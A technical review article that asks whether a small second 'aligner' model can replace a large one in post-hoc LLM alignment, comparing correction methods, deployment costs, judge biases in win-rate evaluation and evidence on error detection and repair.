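# Can a small aligner replace a large one? The cost and capability demands of a second model in LLM alignment

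## Background: aligning a model by adding a second one

Post-hoc alignment changes how a trained language model behaves without changing the model itself. One family of methods adds another model, usually a smaller one, to correct or steer the output of the large model, called the upstream model. A second model is any extra model that must run alongside the upstream model when it answers. An aligner is a second model trained to correct or steer the upstream model's output.

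### Language models, tokens and parameters

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the distribution over next tokens. After "keep your bedroom quiet and", a model might give "dark" a probability of 0.7 and "cool" 0.2, and spread the remaining 0.1 over many thousands of other tokens. A program picks one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution, so a 300-token answer takes 300 such steps. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

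The network's parameters determine what it computes. Most are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A label such as "2B" or "70B" means that a model has 2 billion or 70 billion parameters. Larger models are generally more capable, but they need more memory and more computation for every token.

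Training on a large amount of text teaches a model to continue documents, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only this training, names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

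### Training alignment in, and reasons to leave the weights alone

Aligning a model means bringing its behaviour into line with human intentions and values, which developers usually do by changing its weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict good answers to a set of questions, token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two answers they prefer, and a separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and computes the weight changes directly from the pairs of answers people compared. By 2026, these methods are part of a longer process in which reinforcement learning on tasks with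 checkable answers, such as mathematics, uses a growing share of the computation.

There are several reasons to avoid changing a model's weights, and the plainest is that customers often can't access them. Many strong models are available only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a small model to rewrite finished answers, and they present not needing the original model's weights as one of the method's main advantages.

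Larger upstream models also take more computation to retrain. Lambert reports figures for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers tried four settings for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 graphics processors for 36 hours, or about 37,000 processor-hours in total. A later reinforcement-learning run took 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 more. Most of that computation went into a reasoning model. The DPO stage, a lighter job, needed about 18 hours on 64 processors per setting. Working out the recipe can take 10 to 100 times as much computation as the final runs. Almost no one can afford to develop a leading system from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

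Requirements also change, for example when a fault turns up after release or a new customer has stricter rules, and another round of SFT or RLHF is a slow way to respond. Retraining also risks side effects. Lambert notes that too much preference training can severely harm a model's mathematics or coding. A fixed upstream model keeps its abilities, although an aligner can still spoil a correct answer.

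### What a second model can do to an answer

Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and the upstream model drafts: "Take a sleeping pill every night. Keep your bedroom dark. Coffee after dinner is fine once you are used to it." Only the middle sentence is sound general advice.

In whole-answer correction, the aligner reads the question and the draft, then writes a new answer. It might copy the sentence about the dark bedroom, replace the pill with a regular bedtime, and move the last coffee to lunchtime. Only text passes between the two models, so the method works even if the upstream model is available only through an API. However, the user reads the aligner's version, including any errors it makes about coffee.

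Sentence-level correction begins before the upstream model has finished its answer. Once the upstream model has written "Take a sleeping pill every night", the aligner replaces it with "Go to bed at the same time each night" and returns the text. The upstream model continues from the corrected sentence, perhaps adding advice to get up at a regular hour, and may never write the line about coffee. Lou, Ji and colleagues argue in *Stream Aligner* that this makes more use of the upstream model's existing knowledge, so the aligner can be less capable. The method requires an upstream model that can resume from a partly written answer.

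A second model can also act during generation, by changing the probabilities from which the program picks each token. This is called token-level guidance. Suppose the upstream model has written "Take a" and, ignoring all other tokens, gives "sleeping" a probability of 0.6, "warm" 0.3 and "short" 0.1. The second model supplies factors of 0.2, 2 and 1. Multiplying gives 0.12, 0.60 and 0.10, and dividing by their sum, 0.82, gives new probabilities of about 0.15, 0.73 and 0.12. The most likely next token is now "warm" instead of "sleeping". Proxy-tuning gets its factors from two versions of a small model, one tuned to behave well and one untuned. It subtracts the untuned version's raw scores from the tuned version's and adds the difference to the upstream model's raw scores. Because raw scores are on a logarithmic scale, this addition amounts to multiplying probabilities.

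The drawback is that token-level probabilities are not always available. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, worked with 21 models from nine providers in spring 2026 and found that most of the providers did not expose them.

Finally, the second model may select an answer instead of writing one. The upstream model writes, say, four complete answers about sleep, and the second model scores them and returns the best. Recognising good advice can be easier than writing it, which makes this an attractive job for a small model. But if all four answers recommend the pill, the user will still get that recommendation.

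Each of these interventions can run throughout an answer or only at certain points, such as where the upstream model's probabilities show uncertainty.

### How researchers score the result

Mathematics questions have an answer key, so the natural measure is accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. If an aligner raises accuracy from 50% to 53%, the improvement is 3 percentage points.

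Advice about sleep has no key. Researchers instead put the original and the corrected answer side by side and ask a judge, human or machine, which is better. Ji and colleagues turn the verdicts into a win-rate gain:

win-rate gain = (wins − losses) ÷ (wins + losses + draws) × 100%

Over 100 questions, an aligner with 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 draws has a gain of 20%. A second aligner with 60 wins and 40 losses has the same gain, as does a third with 20 wins, no losses and 80 draws, but the second makes 40 answers worse and the third makes none worse. If a draw counts as half a win, a gain of zero, which means parity, corresponds to an ordinary win rate of 50%, and a gain of 20% corresponds to a win rate of 60%.

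Win rate measures which answer a judge prefers, so a 20% win-rate gain does not mean a 20-point gain in accuracy. If the upstream model solves 50 of 100 mathematics problems, an aligner that sets out the working more neatly but leaves every final result unchanged might win 60 comparisons and lose 40. The win-rate gain would be 20%, while accuracy would stay at 50%. The two measures match only when every win is a wrong answer corrected, every loss is a right answer made wrong, and every other comparison is a draw. Win rate also doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. Ji and colleagues told their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, to avoid ties wherever possible, so a slight improvement can count as much as a large one.

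The abstract of *Stream Aligner* reports an improvement of 3.5% in mathematical ability and of up to 41.2% in helpfulness. Mathematical ability is measured by correct answers and helpfulness by preferences, a difference that is easy to miss because both results are percentages. The figures therefore don't show that the method works twelve times better on helpfulness.

Another weakness of preferences is that long answers tend to win. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 everyday instructions in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when the only change was a request to be concise, and 64.3% when it was a request to be detailed.

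Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts in which the log-odds of a win are the sum of three terms:

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term represents the quality of the model under test, the length term the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction term the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The resulting ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers (the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98). The correction does not fully remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled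 win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. An aligner that pads every answer could therefore still raise its length-controlled win rate, and it could benefit more under the plain win-rate gain, where the only safeguard in *Aligner* is a line telling the judge to watch for verbosity.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Excluding pairs the humans called a tie, the models agreed with the experts 79 to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three verdicts were equally common, correcting for chance would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of about 0.78, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the ties. Whatever the cause,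 a win-rate gain of a few points on conversational answers is weak evidence.

The judges' scores differed much more on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88, while GPT-4o, a successor to the GPT-4 model used as a judge in both *Aligner* and *Stream Aligner*, reached 0.31. Judges of that generation were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which is another reason to prefer an answer key when one exists.

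Newer judges also show less of some old biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the two answers and counted how many verdicts changed beyond the number expected from repetition alone. For five language models from 2026, at most 6 in 100 changed, compared with more than 20 in 100 for each of two older models. The improvement is uneven. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 still reversed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. Padding now tends to make judges less likely to choose an answer, but emotional tone sways new judges as much as it did old ones. Much of what alignment changes in an answer is its tone, so a judge's reaction to tone can be mistaken for a verdict on quality. Lukassen and colleagues caution that their emotional rewrites may also have made the answers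 less clear.

For any second model, we need to know what it requires at deployment and how capable it must be. The deployment requirements are the extra memory, computation and model access it needs, and the delay it adds, each time the system answers. To judge how capable it must be, we need to know how much the final answer depends on the second model's own ability, and whether an aligner of 2 billion parameters can replace one of 70 billion, as Lou and colleagues report for mathematics.

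## What a second model costs to run

Running a second model adds a deployment cost to every answer, however little the model cost to train. The developer pays for training only once and spreads that cost over all the answers the system gives.

### The parts of deployment cost

A model's weights take up a fixed amount of memory on the graphics processors for as long as the model is ready for use. Most of the remaining memory goes to the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests, and the system frees the space when a request ends. *CrossPool* (2026), a paper on serving many models on shared processors, reports that about 90% of the models on the platform OpenRouter receive little traffic. An aligner built for one customer could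 easily receive little traffic too, but its weights would still occupy memory all day.

We measure computation by the number of arithmetic operations. For each token it reads or writes, a model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. This estimate leaves out the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which add little for short texts.

First-token latency is the time from the user's request to the first visible piece of the answer. Total delay is the extra time before the last piece arrives. The two can differ greatly because most chat systems show an answer while the model is still writing it.

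Methods differ in how much access they need to the upstream model. Token-level guidance needs the model's probabilities and often a shared vocabulary, because the system can combine two sets of probabilities directly only if both models divide text into the same tokens. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) lists this requirement as a limitation of the token-level method it introduces, the Residual Alignment Model. Even models in the same family can have different vocabularies, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 do. Other methods change the upstream model's internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output, which are normally available only to whoever runs the model.

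### A worked example

Suppose a 70B upstream model reads a 100-token question and writes a 400-token answer. It processes 500 tokens at 140 billion operations each, or 70 trillion in total. A whole-answer aligner then reads the 500 tokens of question and draft and writes a 400-token corrected answer, so it processes 900 tokens.

| Aligner | Extra weights at 16 bits | Extra operations | Extra computation |
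|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4 GB | 3.6 trillion | 5% |
| 7B | 14 GB | 12.6 trillion | 18% |
| 70B | 140 GB | 126 trillion | 180% |

The percentages follow from a simple formula, which assumes that the corrected answer is as long as the draft:

extra computation = (aligner parameters ÷ upstream parameters) × (prompt + 2 × answer) ÷ (prompt + answer)

The last part of the formula is 1.8 in this example. It approaches 2 when a short question gets a long answer, and 1 when a long document gets a short one. An aligner as large as the upstream model therefore at least doubles the computation. Replacing the 70B aligner with the 2B one would cut the system's total computation by 62%, from 196 trillion operations to about 74 trillion.

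The memory figures assume 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter and are minimums because they exclude the cache. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) gives 14 GB for a 7B model and 26 GB for a 13B model on the same basis. Two processors with 80 GB each can hold the 70B upstream model and leave 20 GB for its cache. Adding a 2B aligner would reduce that to 16 GB, and a 7B aligner would reduce it to 6 GB. A 70B aligner would need at least two more processors. With less room for the cache, the processors can serve fewer users at once. *Nightjar* (2025), which tests a small model running beside a large one, omits some settings at high request rates because the processor ran out of memory.

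### Why delay differs from computation

To write one token, a processor must read all of the model's weights from memory. With a single user, this takes much longer than the arithmetic, and the computing units spend most of their time waiting. With many users, the processor can apply each weight it has read to all their requests at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses this for short texts on a single processor:

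time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ computing speed)

Batch size is the number of requests the processor handles together. When the batch is small, reading the model's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so extra requests add almost no time. Once the batch is large enough that the arithmetic takes longer, every further request slows all the others. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes and performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it reaches that point near 300 requests.

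A model reads text much faster than it writes it, because the tokens it reads already exist and it can process them in parallel. In the example, the 500 tokens that the aligner reads account for more than half of its computation but only a small part of its time.

Erdil cites 2024 speeds of about 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B and 150 for Llama 3 70B. At these speeds, the 70B model takes 2.7 seconds to write its 400 tokens, and an 8B aligner takes 1 second to rewrite them. The 8B aligner adds 38% to the writing time and 21% to the computation, while a 70B aligner adds 100% and 180%. Using an 8B aligner instead of a 70B one therefore cuts the aligner's computation by 89% but its writing time by only 63%.

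Prices also fall more slowly than model size. The same services charged about 20 cents per million tokens for the 8B model and 90 cents for the 70B model. If input and output tokens are priced the same, the 8B aligner adds 40% to the bill.

A smaller aligner reduces first-token latency even less. A whole-answer aligner can't start correcting until the draft is complete, so however fast it is, the user waits 2.7 seconds for the upstream model, then a little longer while the aligner reads the draft. Without an aligner, the first token could appear as soon as the upstream model had read the question, often within a fraction of a second. For a 2,000-token answer, the wait for the draft grows to 13 seconds. To shorten that wait, the aligner has to intervene earlier. Sentence-level correction can show text after the first sentence, and token-level guidance can show it after the first token.

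### Measurements of two models running together

Much of the evidence on running a small model beside a large one comes from speculative decoding, which uses the small model to save time rather than for alignment. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that fit its own probabilities. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested this in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. One pass of a 1B model took about 12.5% as long as one pass of a 70B model, although it had only 1.4% as many parameters. They estimate that one pass of a 0.6B model takes 37.5% as long as one pass of an 8B model, with 7.5% as many parameters. At the 12.5% ratio, a 1B aligner that rewrote whole answers would add at least 12.5% to the writing time, while the operation count suggests less than 3%.

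Some of this gap comes from overhead that doesn't shrink with the model. *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding* (2026) attributes most of a draft model's running time in standard vLLM to coordination by the host computer and launching many small jobs on the graphics processor. This overhead brings the small model's time per token much closer to the large model's than computation alone would. According to the paper, it is a weakness of current software that better engineering could reduce. The overhead probably matters most when two models take turns every few tokens, since a whole-answer aligner takes over only once.

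The time added by extra computation also depends on how busy the system is. On school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, one form of speculative decoding made generation 1.73 times as fast at a batch size of 1, but only 1.21 times as fast at 128. Liu and colleagues explain that small batches leave computing power idle, so the extra work adds little time until the processors are busy. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, models the same decline with Little's law, which states that the number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate multiplied by the time each takes. At ten requests per second, the worked example has about 27 requests with the upstream model at any moment and another ten with an 8B aligner.

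Even for a given model and load, latency depends on how the processors are allocated. In *RouterWise*, Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026) ran several models on shared processors. At the same load, the first-token latency of a 34B model varied more than tenfold, depending on its share of computing power and whether it ran across two processors or four. Over a wide range of loads, a 7B model produced its first token sooner on two processors than on four. A delay reported for an aligner therefore means little without details of the load, the hardware and how the models share it.

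The amount a second model writes also has a large effect on its delay. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares two guard models, which judge whether a text is safe, on 500 prompts with a single H100. The one that gave only a verdict took 0.067 seconds per prompt, and the one that first wrote out its reasoning took 0.664 seconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for commercial use that writes a single token, "allow" or "block", with a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. A whole-answer aligner has to write hundreds of tokens, so guards that give only a verdict are a poor guide to its delay.

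A module can also check every token without writing any text. With 1,000-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, the safety monitor in *ADTGuard* (2026) raised the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds and the time per later token from 18.8 to 21.1 milliseconds, so the whole answer took about 12% longer.

An aligner that copies most of the draft answer may be able to write faster than other models of its size. One form of speculative decoding needs no draft model. It proposes phrases from the input as the next tokens, and the model checks several tokens at a time. Liu and colleagues found this especially effective for code editing, where the output repeats much of the input. On that task, with two 8B models, it outperformed drafting methods that need training. They did not test it on correcting answers, which involves similar repetition.

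Some efficiency claims omit the comparison that would show how much time the second model adds. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) use an 8B reward model to steer an 8B model at uncertain points, and they describe the overhead as minimal. Their method took 367 minutes on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while generating 64 answers and choosing the best took 1,293 minutes. The method is much faster than this very slow alternative, but it still takes almost four minutes per question. The timings don't include the 8B model on its own, which would normally need seconds.

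### Rewriting the question

The second model can also run before the upstream model. *P-Aligner* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3B model to rewrite the user's question, for example by adding background, clarifying the request or asking for a respectful tone. The upstream model answers the rewritten question and can stream its answer. First-token latency then depends on the length of the question instead of the answer, and the method needs only text access.

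To produce training data, Song and colleagues searched through chains of rewrites of 10,000 questions. They scored each rewrite by having an 8B model answer it three times and averaging a reward model's scores for the answers. They then trained the 3B model to prefer the best rewrite to the worst. On 200 everyday instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat GPT-4o's 4.5% of the time with the original wording and 68.5% with P-Aligner's. Part of this gain may come from length, since several rewriting rules call for more detail and the win rate isn't adjusted for length. The gains were smaller on ArenaHard, a set of 500 harder prompts, which Song and colleagues attribute to clearer wording in the original prompts.

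P-Aligner took 108 milliseconds, compared with 5,300 for a live search using GPT-4 and 3,920 for a search using a small local model. Song and colleagues also submitted questions in batches of 25 to 500, with and without the rewriter, and divided the total time by the number of questions. The relative overhead shrank quickly as batches grew. They call the added latency negligible under batched deployment, but their average measures throughput, and each user still waits for the rewriting step.

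A longer question also increases the upstream model's computation. If the rewriter expands the example's 100-token question to 150 tokens, running the rewriter adds about 2% to the computation, and processing the 50 extra tokens with the 70B model adds another 10%. If the answer also gets longer, that adds more.

### Storing corrections in advance

Another way to reduce deployment cost is to consult a capable model during preparation and reuse its advice later. *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. During preparation, the small model works through about 15,000 mathematics problems. When it seems uncertain about a step, the system asks a large model, Qwen3-Max, for guidance, and the small model tries the step again. If the second attempt leads to the right answer, the system stores the small model's internal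 state before the step and the change that the guidance produced.

When the small model reaches a similar state on a new problem, the system retrieves the three closest matches and adds a weighted average of their corrections to the model's internal state. It doesn't call the large model. The 7B model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests rose from 47.5% to 55.4%, slightly above that of an uncorrected 32B model from the same family.

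The method added an average of 3.1 to 4.2% to the running time across the five tests, depending on the size of the model. Individual results ranged from 8% faster to 18% slower, partly because a correction can shorten or lengthen the reasoning that follows. Zhang and colleagues also tried live calls to Qwen3-Max at the same points. For the 3B and 7B models, stored corrections were about as accurate as live calls or better, and needed over 70% fewer output tokens. For the 14B model, live calls were 1.3 percentage points more accurate but produced nearly twice as many tokens.

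The low overhead depends on access to the upstream model's internal states, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. The method also reverses the usual arrangement by having a large model supply the corrections and a small one give the answers. It shows that a corrector can do its work in advance, at least on problems that resemble those the system has stored.

### Published savings that concern training

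The best-known figures on the resources aligners need are for training. Ji and colleagues state that aligning a 70B model takes 11.25 times the resources of training their 7B Aligner if done with DPO, and 22.5 times if done with RLHF. For a 7B upstream model, the ratios are only 1.125 and 2.25. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the tenfold difference in size, so a 70B Aligner would lose most of the advantage.

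They don't show how they calculated these ratios, but counting memory reproduces them exactly. In a common training set-up, each parameter being trained takes 16 bytes, for the weight itself and the data needed to adjust it, and each frozen parameter takes 2. Training an aligner involves only one model, so it takes 16 bytes per parameter. DPO adds a frozen reference copy, which brings the total to 18, and 18 ÷ 16 is 1.125. RLHF trains two models and keeps two frozen, which takes 36, and 36 ÷ 16 is 2.25. If they calculated the ratios this way, the ratios measure memory during training, not processor time.

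The ratios also exclude the cost of the training data, which consists of 50,000 examples with corrections by GPT-4, a 70B Llama 2 model and human annotators. They don't cover deployment either, where Aligner requires running two models and DPO and RLHF require only one. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the extra running cost as a limitation and suggest trying aligners as small as 0.5B.

The paper on the Residual Alignment Model claims a 13.33-fold gain in training efficiency over DPO, but its own figures give a 10.67-fold gain. It counts one forward pass through an 8B model as 1 unit of compute and one backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, as 2 units. For each pair of answers, DPO uses four forward and two backward passes, or 8 units. The 1B aligner uses two of each at an eighth of the compute per pass, or 0.75 units. A 13.33-fold gain would require DPO to use 10 units.

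The same paper's fourfold advantage over supervised fine-tuning, 3 units against 0.75, is arithmetically correct but omits the answers that the 8B model must first write for every training example in the supervised setting. Each answer takes about 1 unit, which reduces the advantage to about 1.7 with a single pass through the data. The upstream model is also briefly fine-tuned before the aligner's training begins, so the method doesn't leave its weights entirely unchanged.

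By a rough calculation, running an aligner can use up the computation it saves in training. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as ordinary use. Suppose a developer trains once through 50,000 examples with the same lengths as in the worked example. Fine-tuning the 70B model would take about 10.5 million trillion operations, and training a 7B whole-answer aligner about 1.9 million trillion. The aligner saves 8.6 million trillion operations in training but adds 12.6 trillion to every answer, so the saving is gone after about 680,000 answers. With a 2B aligner, it is gone after about 2.8 million.

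Trial runs to work out the training recipe raise these thresholds. If those runs multiply both training costs by 100, the top of Lambert's range, the 2B aligner breaks even after about 280 million answers. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that number in about nine months.

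## The argument that a small aligner is enough

A system can depend on having a second model without depending much on how capable that model is. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, measured these two kinds of dependence separately in a system where one model writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and a refiner uses the comments to revise it. When the task was to make computer programs run faster, adding a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters raised the success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points on average, compared with revising without comments. The success rate varied by only 4 points across six critics from 0.6B to 32B. The pattern was reversed for news summaries, where adding the small critic gained about 5 points and results varied by 8 points across the six sizes.

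Capability reliance means this dependence on how good the second model is.

### What replacement means

Replacement means swapping a large aligner for a small one, with the upstream model and task fixed, without a meaningful loss in the final output. As a formula, where the tolerance is the largest loss that the user of the system would accept:

quality with large aligner − quality with small aligner ≤ tolerance

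The upstream model and the task have to stay fixed because both affect how much there is to correct. The large aligner also has to be useful, since two useless aligners would satisfy the formula perfectly. Something close to this happened when Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used Qwen2.5-7B and the much stronger GPT-4o to filter out wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The 7B model came closest to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when a strong model had written the solutions. In those cases neither filter raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

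The claim that a small aligner can replace a large one is easy to confuse with the weaker claims that it helps somewhat or that it gives more benefit per unit of computation. Suppose the 70B upstream model from the worked example solves 50% of a set of problems alone, 60% with a 70B aligner and 54% with a 2B aligner. The 2B aligner adds 4 points for 5% more computation, while the 70B aligner adds 10 points for 180% more, so the 2B aligner gains about 14 times as many points per added operation. But it can replace the 70B aligner only if a loss of 6 points is acceptable.

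A test can also be too small to show a drop in accuracy. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. Two aligners with no significant difference on such a test may still differ by several points.

The argument for replacement has three premises:

1. Correcting an answer takes less ability than producing it.
2. The upstream model's knowledge survives the correction.
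3. The benefit levels off as the aligner grows.

A small aligner can help a much larger model if correction is easy and preserves the larger model's knowledge. It can replace a large aligner only if the benefit of increasing aligner size also levels off at or below the small aligner's size.

### Finding and fixing errors

Ji and colleagues argue that an aligner can be small because it starts from an existing answer and only has to bring it into line with human values. For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. An aligner, however, must both notice what is wrong with an answer and write a better one.

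*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models notice errors that strong models make in mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Other models then marked the same steps. The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. Random guessing gives 50%.

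Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.8%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 86.5%. Among the models that scored between these two, size was a poor guide to ability. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 65.3%, ahead of the older Qwen2.5-72B at 56.0%, and gpt-oss-20B reached 75.2%. The weak checkers all failed by accepting nearly every step. An aligner with this fault would do little harm but would leave most errors in place.

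The good result for gpt-oss-20B relied on long reasoning. When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, it wrote much more before giving a verdict, and its score on a stricter measure rose from 60 to 71. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 short checks made almost no difference. A small aligner that has to reason at length about every answer loses part of its advantage in speed and computation.

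Pandit and colleagues also report evidence for the premise. They had the three strong models check their own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They infer that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But the comparison is less demanding than it looks, because a checker that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps the mathematicians consider correct, which makes the two shares equal. To do better, a checker only has to reject more bad steps than good ones.

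A more serious difficulty is that language models often check an answer by solving the problem again, which takes nearly as much ability as answering it. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, both as writers and as checkers, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one given. When a checker rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own working contained a mistake in 39% of cases.

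Errors also become harder to find as the upstream model improves. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A small aligner paired with a strong upstream model therefore has to find errors that are hard to detect, and it is less able to do so than a large aligner. Small models have improved since these tests, but so have upstream models.

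The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models in three sizes that label answers as safe, controversial or unsafe and detect refusals. The report scores them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the harmful answers and raises few false alarms.

| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, English | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Refusals, XSTest | 93.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
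| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 89.4 | 90.2 | 90.0 |
| Harmful prompts, many languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |

On the two refusal tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters does about as well as one with 8 billion, probably because a refusal is usually recognizable from a few phrases, whereas finding an error in a proof requires following the proof. Size matters more when the guard has to work in many languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap in a second family of guards, with average multilingual F1 scores of 83.6 at 0.6B and 88.4 at 8B.

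An aligner must also correct the faults it detects. When Yang, Harris and colleagues changed the size of the refiner instead of the critic, success at speeding up programs varied by 50 points. On a meeting-scheduling task, success varied by 32 points with the refiner's size and by 9 with the critic's. A refiner that was too small sometimes made the original answer worse.

One of their scheduling examples shows why a small critic can be enough. The draft gave a meeting 60 minutes when it needed 75, and it started another before the person was free. The 0.6B critic flagged only the short meeting, while the 32B critic flagged both problems. Even the incomplete comment gave a capable refiner a problem to fix. A whole-answer aligner is more like the refiner than the critic, because it writes the final text itself. These refiners had only instructions and a few examples, whereas developers train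 aligners specifically to correct answers, and that training may narrow the gap between small and large models.

### Whether the upstream model's knowledge survives

A small aligner contains less knowledge than the upstream model, so it has to preserve what the upstream model got right. It can copy the good parts of a draft, or return the text to the upstream model to continue, as in Lou and colleagues' method.

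*DeepCritic* (2025) suggests that returning an answer to the upstream model for revision can be effective. It trains a 7B critic to look for the first mistake in a mathematics solution, and the upstream model then revises its own work. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the critic's comments raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 77% to 82% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 74% to 77.2%. This is a net reduction in wrong answers of about 22% for the larger model and 12% for the smaller one. Since both used the same critic, the difference must come from the upstream models, either from their ability to use the comments or from the kind of mistakes they made.

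Copying is less reliable than it sounds. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to edit real documents and then undo the edit. One task was to split an account ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them. A perfect model would restore the original exactly. After one edit and its reversal, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8% for similarity to the originals. GPT 5 scored 91.5%, the smaller GPT 5 Mini 86.3% and the still smaller GPT 5 Nano 30.3%.

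This test is harsher than correcting a chat answer. The documents were several thousand tokens long, the edits reorganised them thoroughly, and each request included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant material. An aligner with a 300-token draft and training in copying should do far better than GPT 5 Nano did here. The type of error is still a concern, because the models made few but serious errors. If an aligner changes one number in an otherwise improved answer, a judge who compares the two versions for helpfulness may well miss it.

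### When repairs outweigh damage

A simple model shows how errors fixed and errors introduced combine. Let p be the upstream model's accuracy. The repair rate g is the share of wrong answers that the aligner puts right, and the damage rate b is the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

final accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)g

If a model answers a fraction p of questions correctly, and an aligner repairs a fraction g of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of the right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − p)g − pb. The aligner therefore helps only when p is below g ÷ (g + b). For example, an aligner that repaired 20% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones would help only if the model's original accuracy were below 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%.

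| Upstream accuracy | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 4% | 4% | 80% |
| 95% | 1% | 4.75% | 91.25% |

The same aligner improves a weak upstream model's answers and worsens a strong one's, even though it behaves the same way with both. Most of the strong model's answers are already right, so the aligner has few errors to fix and many correct answers it can spoil.

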